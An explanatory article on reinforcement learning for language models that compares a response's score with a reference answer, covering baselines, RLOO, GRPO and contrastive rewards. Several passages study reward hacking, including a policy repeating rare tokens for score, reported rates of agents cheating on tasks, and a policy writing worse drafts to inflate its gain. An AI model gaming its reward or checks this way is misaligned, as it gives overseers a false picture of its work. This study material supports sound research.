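# Training language models to improve on a reference answer

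## What does it mean to train a model against a reference answer?

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to possible continuations of a text and writes by sampling from them. The text a user supplies is the prompt, and the text the model writes back is the response. Developers first train the model to predict the next word in a very large amount of text. They then train it further to make its responses useful, and much of this later training uses scores. The model writes a response, a separate program scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely.

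The score used in training usually depends only on the prompt and the response. Some methods also compare the response with a particular other answer to the same prompt, called the reference response or simply the reference. It might be something a person wrote or an earlier attempt by the model. Proponents claim that the comparison makes the training signal less noisy and leaves less room for a model to earn high scores with bad answers.

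Researchers call the model being trained the policy, a term from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and reward. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. For a language model, the action is a whole response, so the policy is a probability distribution over responses $y$ to a prompt $x$, written $\pi(y \mid x)$.

### Where the scores come from

Nobody has a formula for a good summary or a helpful reply, but people can usually say which of two they prefer. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used such preferences for training. They collected Reddit posts with the short summaries the posters had written, showed hired labellers pairs of summaries of the same post, and asked which was better. They used roughly 65,000 of these comparisons to train a reward model, a language model with an extra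 output layer that returns a single number $r(x,y)$ for a prompt $x$ and a response $y$.

The link between choices and numbers is the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons. It sets the probability that a judge prefers response $y_1$ to response $y_2$ at

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

If the reward model scores one summary 2.0 and another 1.0, the difference is 1, and the formula gives a 73% chance that the labeller picks the higher-scoring one. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Training minimises a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the labeller's choice. In the 73% case, the loss is 0.31 if the labeller picks the higher-scoring summary and 1.31 if the labeller picks the other, so training changes the scores most when the model gave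 the labeller's choice a low probability.

The formula uses only the difference between scores, so scores of 102 and 101 also give 73%, and a score of 2.0 has no meaning on its own. Stiennon and colleagues dealt with this by shifting all the scores at the end of training so that the human-written summaries averaged zero. But a single shift can't correct offsets that vary between prompts. The labellers only compare answers to the same prompt, so a reward model could add five points to every answer to one prompt and nothing to the answers to another without changing its loss. Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Reward Models*, identify this as a source of trouble in the next stage of training, since in theory it can add an arbitrary amount of noise to the useful signal.

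### How the scores change the model

In the next stage the policy writes responses to a stream of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm changes the policy's parameters $\theta$ after each batch. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reduces the many algorithms in use to one shape, which for whole responses looks like this:

$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; \big(r(x,y) - b\big)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x).$$

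The right-hand factor is the direction in parameter space that makes this response more probable. The bracket, called the advantage, is the response's reward minus the baseline $b$, which is the reward expected for that prompt. It sets how far to move along that direction, and whether to move forwards or backwards. With a baseline of 1.0, a response that scores 2.0 becomes more likely and a response that scores 0.5 becomes less likely.

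Some developers get the baseline by training a critic, a second network that predicts the expected reward. Others sample several responses to the same prompt and use their average score. The score of a reference response can also be the baseline.

Left to itself, this procedure can carry the policy a long way from where it began. The usual brake is the KL penalty, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Before training begins, the developers set aside a frozen copy of the policy, the starting model. Each response then earns

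$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)},$$

where $\beta$ sets how much the movement costs. Suppose the policy has become ten times as likely as the starting model to write some response. The logarithm of ten is about 2.3, so with $\beta = 0.1$ that response loses 0.23 points. It has to be at least that much better, in the reward model's scoring, to be worth the move.

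Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy varied, when it might otherwise collapse onto a single style of answer, and it keeps the responses similar to those the reward model was trained on. But Lambert notes that many developers switch the penalty off when they train models to reason, where a program can often check the answer directly.

The second of those reasons matters because the reward model is only a stand-in for what people want. Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without improving, or while worsening, what the reward was meant to measure. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines it for computer tasks as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent. Lambert gives a crude example in which a policy produces useless output by repeating rare tokens (tokens are the word fragments a model reads and writes) because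 an accident of the reward model's training makes those tokens raise the score.

Training tends to find such accidents. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain why in *The Flip Side of RLHF*. The reward model learns from a fixed set of examples while the policy keeps changing, so the policy's responses become less like those examples and the reward model makes more mistakes in scoring them. Maximising the score then amplifies the mistakes. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests from December 2026, reports that agents cheated on ordinary tasks in 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen.

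### Absolute and relative objectives

With these pieces in place, the ordinary goal of training fits on one line. The developers look for the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[\,r(x,y)\,\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{start}}).$$

The $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average over prompts and over the responses that the policy writes. This is the absolute objective: the score of a response, given the prompt alone. A relative objective puts in its place some quantity that depends on the reference $y_{\text{ref}}$ as well. Mahan and colleagues write down the simplest case, in which the reference's score comes off the response's score:

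$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[\,r(x,y) - r(x,y_{\text{ref}})\,\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{start}}).$$

The word "reference" has two meanings here. Most papers, including Mahan and colleagues', call the starting model the "reference policy" or "reference model" and write it $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, so the same label applies to both the starting model and the reference response within one formula. The reference response is a single piece of text, whereas the starting model is a distribution over every text the model could write. The comparison with the reference response uses the reward model's estimate of quality, so a response identical to the reference gets a difference of zero, however likely the starting model was to write it. The KL penalty measures how far the policy has moved from the starting model, so a response that both are equally likely to write adds nothing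 to the penalty, however good or bad it is.

A reference answer is easy to confuse with the reference model in a KL penalty because the answer often comes from that same model. Mahan and colleagues allow the reference answer to be either written by a human or sampled from the model before reinforcement learning, which is normally also the model the KL penalty uses. Even then, a developer can drop the KL penalty and keep the reference answer, or drop the reference answer and keep the penalty.

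### Three places for the reference

Training can subtract the reference's score from an answer's score, use the reference in a comparison, or include it in the model's input. The following example, mostly from Mahan and colleagues, illustrates all three. The prompt is "Name two animal species that live in the ocean." The reference is "Common ocean animals include sharks, whales, and dolphins", which is true but names three animals instead of two. The policy has written two candidates, "Dolphin and shark" and a worse one added here, "Octopus". Suppose a reward model scores the reference 1.0 and the candidates 2.0 and 0.5.

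| Response | Score | Score minus the reference's | Chance of beating the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Dolphin and shark" | 2.0 | +1.0 | 73% |
| "Octopus" | 0.5 | −0.5 | 38% |
| The reference itself | 1.0 | 0 | 50% |

Subtracting the reference's score from each candidate's score gives the training algorithm +1.0 and −0.5 instead of 2.0 and 0.5. The candidates are still 1.5 points apart, but zero now marks the reference's score for this prompt. If the reward model adds five points to every answer to this prompt, the subtraction removes them. Mahan and colleagues credit the idea to Stiennon and colleagues, among others, but the 2020 paper by Stiennon and colleagues describes a single shift for the whole dataset, which leaves differences between prompts unchanged.

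**Comparison.** Here the reward is the output of a contest between the response and the reference. One way to get it is to put the score difference through the Bradley–Terry formula, which gives the win probabilities in the last column. (The method Preference as Reward trains on a quantity of this kind.) Subtraction and win probability are closely related, as Mahan and colleagues show by turning the formula round:

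$$r(x,y) - r(x,y_{\text{ref}}) = \log \frac{P(y \succ y_{\text{ref}} \mid x)}{1 - P(y \succ y_{\text{ref}} \mid x)}.$$

The score difference is the logarithm of the odds of winning. A difference of 1.0 means odds of about 2.7 to 1, or a 73% chance of winning. For a given prompt and reference, ranking candidates by score difference or by probability of winning gives the same order, but the spacing between them differs.

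A judge can compare two answers directly, without scoring each one separately. Mahan and colleagues give a language model the prompt and both answers, ask it for the letter of the better answer, and read off the probability it assigns to each letter. This is more general than Bradley–Terry because the verdicts don't have to follow from one number per answer. In their example, the judge they had trained on preference data picked "Dolphin and shark" over the longer list, on the ground that the user had asked for two species. The same kind of model without that training wrote that the longer list could be more helpful. A policy trained against the second kind of judge might well learn to pad its answers. Other systems train a model to read two responses and output how much better one is than the other, which is a gap reward.

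**Input.** In the third arrangement, the policy takes both the question and the reference as input. Given "Common ocean animals include sharks, whales, and dolphins", it has to write a better answer, perhaps by cutting the list to two. The policy is now $\pi(y \mid x, y_{\text{ref}})$, a distribution over improvements to a given answer. If the model wrote the reference itself, the reference is a draft. The new answer still has to be scored, either by a plain reward model, by subtracting the reference's score from its own, or by comparing the two answers directly. PIT, a method for learning self-improvement from preference data, uses this kind of input with a reward for the quality gap between the new answer and the reference.

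A policy trained with the reference in its input learns to improve on an answer it can see, so it needs an answer to improve on every time someone uses it. It must write a draft first or get one from elsewhere. With subtraction or comparison, the reference is used only to score the policy's answer, so the policy never sees it and needs no reference once training ends.

### A bar to beat or a target to match

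All of this treats the reference as a bar that the response should beat, in whatever way the judge recognises. Machine learning also has a much older use for a reference answer, as a target that the response should resemble. In the ocean example, training towards the target would raise the probability of the exact words "Common ocean animals include sharks, whales, and dolphins", including the surplus whales, and "Dolphin and shark" would count as a deviation.

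Stiennon and colleagues used the same human-written summaries in both ways. As targets, the summaries were used in supervised training, where the model learns to give high probability to what the human wrote, and in ROUGE, an automatic metric that scores a summary by its overlap with the human one. According to the paper, imitation is a flawed goal because it penalises a harmless synonym in the same way as an invented fact, and rewards the model for reproducing bad human summaries as well as good ones.

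The evaluation used the human-written summaries as a baseline and measured how often labellers preferred the model's summary. They preferred a supervised model's summaries 43% of the time. For a model a tenth of that size, trained on human preferences, the figure was 61%. A larger preference-trained model was still preferred about 65% of the time after a correction for its longer summaries. Perfect imitation would score near 50%, because labellers would be choosing between two summaries of the same kind, so the preference-trained models did better than they could have by copying.

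That result favours learning from preferences over imitation. It is not evidence for relative training, because outputs were compared with the reference answers only during evaluation. During training, the policy maximised the absolute score, shifted by the same constant throughout.

Using the reference as a target to match is still the right choice when there is one correct answer. For example, a program can mark a mathematics problem by checking the model's final number against the known solution, which is often also called a "reference answer". A response either matches that solution or is wrong, so it cannot improve on it. Using the reference as a bar to beat makes sense for summaries, advice and explanations, where there may be a better answer that nobody has written down. This requires a way to identify the better answer, and most of these methods use a learned model that is as prone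 to error as any other reward model.

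## Does subtracting the reference's score change the goal or only the noise?

When training subtracts the reference's score, the amount subtracted for a given prompt doesn't depend on what the policy writes, so it comes straight out of the average:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y) - r(x,y_{\text{ref}})\big] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - r(x,y_{\text{ref}}).$$

Subtracting the reference's score lowers every policy's average score by the same amount, so the same policy is optimal under the relative and absolute objectives. This is still true with a KL penalty, because the penalty doesn't involve the reference's score.

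Subtracting the reference's score leaves the incentive for reward hacking in place. Suppose a nonsense response exploits a flaw in the reward model and scores 50, while an honest answer scores 9 and the reference scores 8. After subtraction, the nonsense scores 42 and the honest answer scores 1. The gap between them is still 41 points, so a policy that maximises the score after subtraction will still write nonsense. If plain subtraction protects against reward hacking at all, it must do so without changing the policy's goal.

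However, training can only estimate the true average from a limited number of sampled responses, and subtracting the reference's score can greatly change how noisy that estimate is.

### Why the average update stays the same

To improve the policy, the algorithm needs the gradient of the expected reward, which is the direction in parameter space that raises it fastest. For one prompt,

$$\nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x,y) = \sum_y r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big].$$

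The last step uses a fact from calculus: the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm. This fact turns a sum over every possible text into an average over the policy's own responses, which a developer can estimate by sampling a few. This estimate is the basis of REINFORCE, a 1992 algorithm that most later methods build on.

Now subtract a number $b$ from the reward. The estimate gains an extra term, whose average is

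$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[b\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = b \sum_y \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = b\, \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = b\, \nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

The probabilities of all responses add up to 1, so a change in the parameters that makes some responses more likely must make others less likely, and the extra pushes from subtracting $b$ cancel on average. *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning* (Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues, 2016) gives this proof and points out that $b$ may even depend on the policy's parameters, but not on the sampled response.

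The same argument applies to each token. *KL for a KL* (2026) explains that the baseline for a token may depend on everything the policy has written so far, as long as it doesn't depend on the token being sampled. The reference can also be random. If the developers draw a new reference from the starting model each time, its score will vary, but that score is independent of the response being scored, so it still adds nothing on average.

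### How much noise a reference removes

Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, which score 9 and 8. The policy has one parameter $\theta$ and picks the better answer with probability $p = e^\theta/(e^\theta + 1)$. At the start $\theta = 0$, so each answer has probability 0.5. The gradient of the log probability is then $+0.5$ for the better answer and $-0.5$ for the worse one.

With nothing subtracted, the update is $9 \times 0.5 = 4.5$ if the policy samples the better answer and $8 \times (-0.5) = -4$ if it samples the worse one. The mean update is 0.25, which correctly favours the better answer, but each update is at least sixteen times as large as the mean, and half of them favour the worse answer. The table shows how the updates change with the baseline. Its last column gives the number of samples needed to reduce the standard error to half the mean.

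| Subtracted | Update after the 9 | Update after the 8 | Mean | Variance | Samples needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +4.5 | −4.0 | 0.25 | 18.1 | 1,156 |
| 2 | +3.5 | −3.0 | 0.25 | 10.6 | 676 |
| 8 | +0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 4 |
| 8.5 | +0.25 | +0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 1 |

The variance here is $(8.5 - b)^2/4$, so it grows with the distance between the reference's score, $b$, and the policy's average score of 8.5. Compared with no baseline, a poor reference that scores 2 removes about 40% of the variance, and one that scores 8 removes more than 99%. But a reference can be too good, since a score of 17 would give the same variance as no baseline, and a higher score would give more.

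The example also shows why a reward model's arbitrary offsets are harmful. If the reward model adds five points to every answer to this prompt, the scores become 14 and 13, and with no baseline the variance rises from 18.1 to 45.6. Subtracting the reference's score removes the offset and the extra noise it causes.

### Critics, greedy answers and groups

The reference's score is one of several candidates for $b$. A running average of all past rewards takes the least compute, but it is the same for every prompt, so it can't correct for offsets that vary between prompts or for some questions being harder than others.

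In Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), long the standard algorithm for training on preferences, a critic predicts the score from the prompt and the text so far. Li, Xu and colleagues (2023) found in *ReMax* that the critic and its training took up 46% of the GPU memory when training a model with 7 billion parameters, compared with 4% for the reward model.

PPO can also use the critic's predictions in place of part of the actual reward, which reduces noise but brings the critic's mistakes into the gradient. A setting called $\lambda$ controls how much it relies on those predictions. In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) varied this setting on models based on Llama-7B. The reward was highest at $\lambda = 1$, where the algorithm uses the actual score of the finished response and the critic serves only as a baseline, and it fell steadily as $\lambda$ decreased. They argue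 that a pretrained model already puts most of its probability on a few sensible continuations, so noise is less of a problem than for a system that learns from scratch. Their simpler policy-gradient method beat PPO by 3.2% to 20.3% in win rate, depending on the dataset and model. However, in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) found that PPO performed about as well as a method with no critic.

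The policy can also supply its own reference. Rennie and colleagues did this in self-critical sequence training, a method they used to train a program that captions images. For each image, the program samples one caption at random and writes a second one greedily, taking the most probable word at every step. The greedy caption's score is the baseline, so training makes the sampled caption more likely only if it scores higher than what the program would have written in normal use.

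They measured the results with CIDEr, an automatic score for how well a caption agrees with human ones. One of their models scored 90.9 after learning to imitate human captions, 104.9 with MIXER, an earlier method that learns its baseline, and 106.3 with the self-critical method. Most of the gain therefore came from training on the score, and switching from MIXER to the self-critical method added only 1.4 points. *A Better Variant of Self-Critical Sequence Training* (2020) reported lower gradient variance after replacing the greedy baseline with a different one.

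ReMax applies the self-critical idea to language models. It needs one extra response per prompt but no critic. On four GPUs, a pass through the data took 2.4 hours with ReMax and 6.0 hours with PPO, which had to move data out of GPU memory. Both ended with an average reward of 5.13 on held-out prompts. GPT-4 rated the ReMax model's answers better than the PPO model's on 63.6% of 805 separate questions. Li and colleagues think this may be because ReMax has fewer settings to tune, which makes the result stronger evidence for a simpler method than for a better baseline.

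Their proof that the greedy baseline reduces variance covers only the case of two possible one-token answers, where the better answer has a probability of 0.5 or less. The probability limit matters when answers are scored simply as right or wrong. Suppose a policy already gives the right answer 90% of the time, for a reward of 1, and otherwise gets 0. The greedy answer is the right one, so the baseline is 1. In the one-parameter model above, this baseline raises the variance 81-fold, from 0.0009 to 0.0729. Right answers now produce no update, so the policy learns only from the wrong ones.

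The remaining option is to sample several responses to the same prompt and compare them with each other. In REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), which Ahmadian and colleagues brought to preference training, the baseline for each response is the average reward of the others. For $G$ responses, the advantage of response $i$ is

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} r_j.$$

The policy samples the responses independently, so the others don't depend on response $i$ and the proof applies. In the two-answer example with $G = 2$, the two samples match half the time and produce no update. The rest of the time, one scores 9 and the other 8, so the advantages are $+1$ and $-1$ and the average update is 0.5. The mean update is therefore 0.25, as it should be, and the variance is 0.0625.

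Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) comes from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which introduced it in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) and sampled 64 responses to each question. It has since become the most common choice for training models to reason. Its advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}.$$

The mean includes the response's own reward, so the baseline depends on the response. This is harmless because it shortens the expected update without changing its direction. Gong, Ye and colleagues (2026) show in *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning* that, without the division by the standard deviation, the expected update is $(G-1)/G$ times the true gradient, where $G$ is the group size. The update is therefore short by half for a group of two and by less than 2% for a group of 64. Dividing by the standard deviation, however, does change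 the goal.

### Which baseline is best?

Many papers say that the best baseline is the policy's expected reward for the prompt. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) is one of them. It's a good rule of thumb but not quite true. As *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) shows, the constant baseline with the least variance is a weighted average of the rewards, in which each response counts in proportion to the squared size of its gradient:

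$$b^* = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\rVert^2\, r(x,y)\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\rVert^2\big]}.$$

The best baseline equals the expected reward only if the rewards and the squared gradients are uncorrelated. They were uncorrelated in the example because both answers had gradients of the same size. Once the policy picks the better answer 90% of the time, they become correlated. Rare responses have large gradients, so the answer that scores 8 gets more weight in the baseline than its 10% probability. The expected reward is then 8.9, but the best baseline is 8.1.

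Here the variance is 5.9 with no baseline, 0.058 with the expected reward and zero with the best baseline, so using the expected reward gets 99% of the benefit. The gap between the expected reward and the best baseline could be wider in a real model, where responses vary a lot in length and longer ones tend to have larger gradients. *On-Policy RL with Optimal Reward Baseline* (2025) assumes that the squared gradient grows in proportion to length, which reduces the formula for the best baseline to an average of the rewards weighted by length. If a response of 100 tokens scores 9 and one of 300 tokens scores 8, that baseline is 8.25, while the plain average is 8.5. *The Optimal Token Baseline* (2026) derives the same weighting by gradient size and considers the problem for very long responses.

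Nobody knows the true expected reward either, so a group average has to stand in for it. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) compares this with an imaginary algorithm that is told the true value, and proves that the two perform equally well in the limit. Gong and colleagues work out what the estimate costs before that limit. If the algorithm samples $B$ prompts and $G$ responses to each, the mean squared error of the leave-one-out gradient is

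$$\frac{c_1}{B} + \frac{c_2}{BG} + \frac{c_3}{BG(G-1)}.$$

The constant $c_1$ measures how much the true gradient differs from prompt to prompt, and $c_2$ measures the noise from sampling responses that would remain if the baseline were the exact expected reward. The third term arises because the baseline has to be estimated from the other responses, and it shrinks quickly as the group grows.

No baseline affects $c_1$. A reference answer can reduce only the noise from the policy's sampling of responses, so if most of the error comes from the choice of prompts, even a perfect reference won't help much.

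The formula also gives the best group size when the total number of responses is fixed, $G^* = 1 + \sqrt{c_3/c_1}$. If $c_3$ is nine times $c_1$, four responses per prompt is best, and larger groups take samples that would be better used on new prompts. Gong and colleagues found that the best size changes during training. Their method estimates it as training goes on, and in their experiments on mathematics and programming it outperformed every fixed size they tried.

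### A fixed reference cancels inside a group

Suppose a developer already uses RLOO or GRPO and decides to subtract a reference's score as well. Every response in the group has the same reference, so every reward falls by the same amount, and so does the average:

$$\big(r_i - r_{\text{ref}}\big) - \operatorname{mean}\big(r_1 - r_{\text{ref}}, \dots, r_G - r_{\text{ref}}\big) = r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G).$$

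Subtracting the same number from every score doesn't change their standard deviation, so GRPO's division by it makes no difference here. In the earlier ocean example, the two candidates scored 2.0 and 0.5 and the reference scored 1.0. The candidates' average is 1.25, which puts them at $+0.75$ and $-0.75$. Subtracting the reference's score first changes their scores to 1.0 and $-0.5$ and the average to 0.25, which again puts them at $+0.75$ and $-0.75$. The training run is the same as it would be if the developer had never scored the reference.

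The reference's score cancels whether the reference is good or bad, as long as the whole group shares it. If each response had its own randomly drawn reference, the scores wouldn't cancel. In RLOO, they would add noise without changing the average update, because they would be unrelated to the responses.

In theory, subtracting the reference's score also leaves the advantage unchanged when the algorithm uses an ideal critic, because the critic lowers its prediction by the same amount. Real critics make mistakes, so methods like contrastive rewards, which subtract the scores of baseline answers from the reward before PPO uses it, could still help. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) provide some indirect support in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, which introduced Preference as Reward (PAR). They found that PAR made less difference under GRPO than under two algorithms that use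 a critic, and they suspect that much of its benefit comes from keeping the critic stable. PAR also applies a sigmoid to the difference in scores, so their result doesn't isolate the effect of subtraction.

### When the goal does change

The proof assumes that the subtracted number does not depend on the sampled response, and that the algorithm uses the difference unchanged. Quite a few methods in use break one of these assumptions.

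Passing the difference through a nonlinear function, such as PAR's sigmoid, changes the goal, because the policy no longer maximises the average score. With a reference score of 1, raising a response's score from 1 to 2 adds 0.23 to the reward, while raising it from 5 to 6 adds about 0.01.

A baseline that depends on the response can do more damage. Suppose the developers have several reference answers for each prompt and compare each response with the one it most resembles. In the two-answer example, say the answer that scores 9 resembles a reference that scores 9, and the answer that scores 8 resembles one that scores 7. The differences are 0 and $+1$. The average update changes from $+0.25$ to $-0.25$, so training makes the worse answer more likely. To be safe, the developers have to choose the reference before they look at the response.

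Dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, changes how much each prompt counts. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, worked this out for rewards of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Let $p$ be the policy's chance of answering a prompt correctly. Plain REINFORCE maximises the average of $p$ over the prompts. GRPO comes close to maximising the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$, whose slope is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. That slope is 2 for a prompt the policy gets right half the time and about 10 for one it gets right 1% or 99% of the time, so the same small gain in $p$ counts about five times as much on the second kind of prompt.

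The change makes no difference for a single prompt, since both quantities are highest when $p = 1$. A model flexible enough to answer every prompt correctly would also reach the same end point either way. The change can matter for a real model, which has to trade some prompts off against others. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer GRPO's weighting to the plain average, and expect the best choice to depend on the task.

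Two other popular methods treat the standard deviation differently from GRPO, according to Bay and Yearick's *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026). Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by it, and DAPO discards groups where it is zero because the answers are all right or all wrong. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) argues that keeping only the mixed groups distorts the advantages. For example, with two responses per prompt, every mixed group has one right answer and one wrong one, so the right answer's advantage over the group average is always 0.5. It should be 0.9 on a prompt where the policy succeeds 10% of the time and 0.1 on one where it succeeds 90% of the time.

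Discarding groups with identical rewards doesn't necessarily change the goal, because those groups produce no update anyway. If the developers replace each one with another prompt drawn at random, and don't divide by the standard deviation, the average update gets larger but keeps its direction. The goal would change if they kept sampling the same prompt until they got a group with differing rewards, because prompts that rarely produce such a group would then count for too much.

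GRPO also divides each response's update by the response's length, which *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) identifies as a second bias. Each token in a 1,000-token wrong answer gets a tenth of the penalty it would get in a 100-token one, so among wrong answers, training favors longer ones. The paper suggests that this may explain part of the steady growth in response length during the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model. It also found the same division in several open-source versions of PPO, so the problem isn't limited to group-based methods.

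The last exception is a reference that the policy can influence. If a policy were judged by how far one of its responses beat another, the average difference would be zero however good the policy became, and there would be nothing to maximise. ReMax's reference also comes from the policy and improves with it, but ReMax avoids this problem by treating the greedy answer's score as a fixed number at every step. The algorithm uses the difference to make the sampled response more or less likely, and never adjusts the greedy answer for its part in that difference.

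Subtracting the draft's score does change the goal if the policy writes both the draft and the revision, and the algorithm trains both on the gap between their scores. The policy can then raise its reward by writing a worse draft. For example, a draft that scores 7 and a revision that scores 9 earn 2 points, while a draft that scores 2 and a revision that scores 8 earn 6.

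## Why has subtracting a reference's score helped in practice?

Before anyone subtracted a separate reference score for each prompt, developers shifted all the scores by the same amount, as Stiennon and colleagues did. OpenAI used the same method two years later for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes shifting the scores so that the answers written by labellers averaged zero.

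A shift like this can't help training much. In both projects the critic started as a copy of the reward model, so its predictions should have shifted by the same amount as the rewards, leaving the advantages unchanged.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced a way to train on preferences without a separate reward model, gives a reason to subtract a different score for each prompt. It describes a normalising term that varies by prompt and acts as a baseline, and it treats the score of a human answer as a one-sample estimate of that term.

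### Contrastive rewards

Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards*, tested the per-prompt version directly. Before reinforcement learning begins, the starting model writes $k$ answers to every training prompt. The reward model scores each of them once, and the developers store the average. During PPO, each new response then earns

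$$r_{\text{contrast}}(x,y) = r(x,y) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} r(x, y_{\text{ref},j}).$$

This adds almost nothing to the cost of PPO itself, because the sampling and scoring of references happen beforehand.

Shen and colleagues used Llama 7B for both the policy and the reward model. They trained on Anthropic's conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness, the Reddit summaries, and a safety dataset from Peking University (PKU). GPT-4 compared the trained models' answers in both orders, and a verdict that changed with the order counted as a tie. Three people then judged the ties by majority vote. The table gives the published results against plain PPO with $k = 5$, in percent. The margin is wins minus losses.

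| Task | Wins | Ties | Losses | Margin with human help | Margin from GPT-4 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 32.4 | 52.9 | 14.7 | 17.7 | 11.0 |
| Helpfulness | 58.0 | 7.0 | 35.0 | 23.0 | 9.8 |
| Summaries | 59.0 | 13.0 | 31.0 | 28.0 | 27.0 |
| PKU safety | 36.7 | 32.7 | 30.6 | 6.1 | 7.1 |

The summary row adds up to 103%. If only one of its three numbers is wrong, the true margin is between 25 and 31 points, so the result still holds. The figures in the helpfulness row are identical to the ones the paper gives for contrastive rewards against DPO on summaries, which looks like a copying error. Elsewhere the paper reports 48.0% wins, 22.5% ties and 29.5% losses for what should be the same helpfulness test, so the margin is probably 18.5 points.

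The first three tasks used about 100 prompts each, which gives each margin a standard error of roughly 7 to 9 points. Those three leads are probably real for the models compared, though a second training run might produce different leads. The PKU lead is small enough to be due to chance.

People judged only the cases GPT-4 couldn't settle, so the human column is also a weaker independent check than it looks. On summaries, going by the published figures, they preferred contrastive rewards in 20 of those cases and plain PPO in 19, so nearly all of the 28-point lead came from GPT-4's judgments.

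Two other reward models served as automatic judges and gave different results. UltraRM preferred the contrastive model to plain PPO 54.4% of the time on Anthropic's conversations and 51.8% on PKU, which is close to even, but 74.0% on summaries. PairRM preferred it about 76% of the time on all three datasets. PairRM also preferred the contrastive model over plain PPO more often than over the starting model. This suggests that PairRM rated plain PPO below the model PPO started from, which would make plain PPO a weak baseline.

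Shen and colleagues ran a separate test on Mistral-7B. The score on MT-Bench, a ten-point test of conversation, barely changed, from 6.88 with plain PPO to 6.90. But the average success rate of attacks designed to draw out dangerous answers fell from 11.6% to 4.3%.

### Does averaging more references help?

Shen and colleagues conclude that using more references (a larger $k$) gives larger gains. On helpfulness, the margin over plain PPO rose from 2.9 points with one reference to 14.7 with three and 18.5 with five. On harmlessness, the margin showed no clear trend, falling from 15.7 to 11.7 and then rising to 17.7.

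The summarization results are harder to interpret. The paper reports gains of 3 points with one reference and 15 with three, but its published percentages show losses of the same size if the columns are read in the order that fits every other row. UltraRM preferred the contrastive model at all three settings (74%, 81% and 80%), so the win and loss columns were most likely swapped in those two rows. Otherwise, the method made summaries worse until it used five references.

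Averaging over several references should help somewhat. Suppose the scores of answers to a prompt have variance $\sigma^2$, and the policy still resembles the starting model. The average squared difference between a response's score and the mean score of $k$ references is then $\sigma^2(1 + 1/k)$, which falls by 40%, from $2\sigma^2$ to $1.2\sigma^2$, when one reference is replaced by five. But if the scores average 8 with a standard deviation of about 1, subtracting a single reference's score already reduces the average squared reward from 65 to 2, and using four more references only reduces it to 1.2. A jump from almost no gain to 18.5 points is larger than one would expect from this arithmetic. Fu and colleagues, whose method also puts the difference through a sigmoid, found that one reference did about as well as ten.

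### A second change to the reward

The largest doubt about the comparison is whether the plain PPO runs divided rewards by their running standard deviation, which the paper doesn't make clear. The PPO code that Shen and colleagues started from does this, but they found that it slowed learning badly and that removing it worked better.

Without it, they argue, subtracting from the reward acts like a lower learning rate. They therefore multiply the contrastive reward by

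$$\lambda = \frac{\text{running mean of } r(x,y)}{\text{running mean of } r_{\text{contrast}}(x,y)}.$$

If the policy's answers average 9 and the references average 8, the contrastive reward averages 1, so $\lambda = 9$. Two answers that were one point apart are now nine points apart. If the KL penalty keeps its usual coefficient, as the paper's objective suggests, it is nine times weaker relative to the reward. The best policy under this objective can therefore move much further from the starting model than it could under plain PPO.

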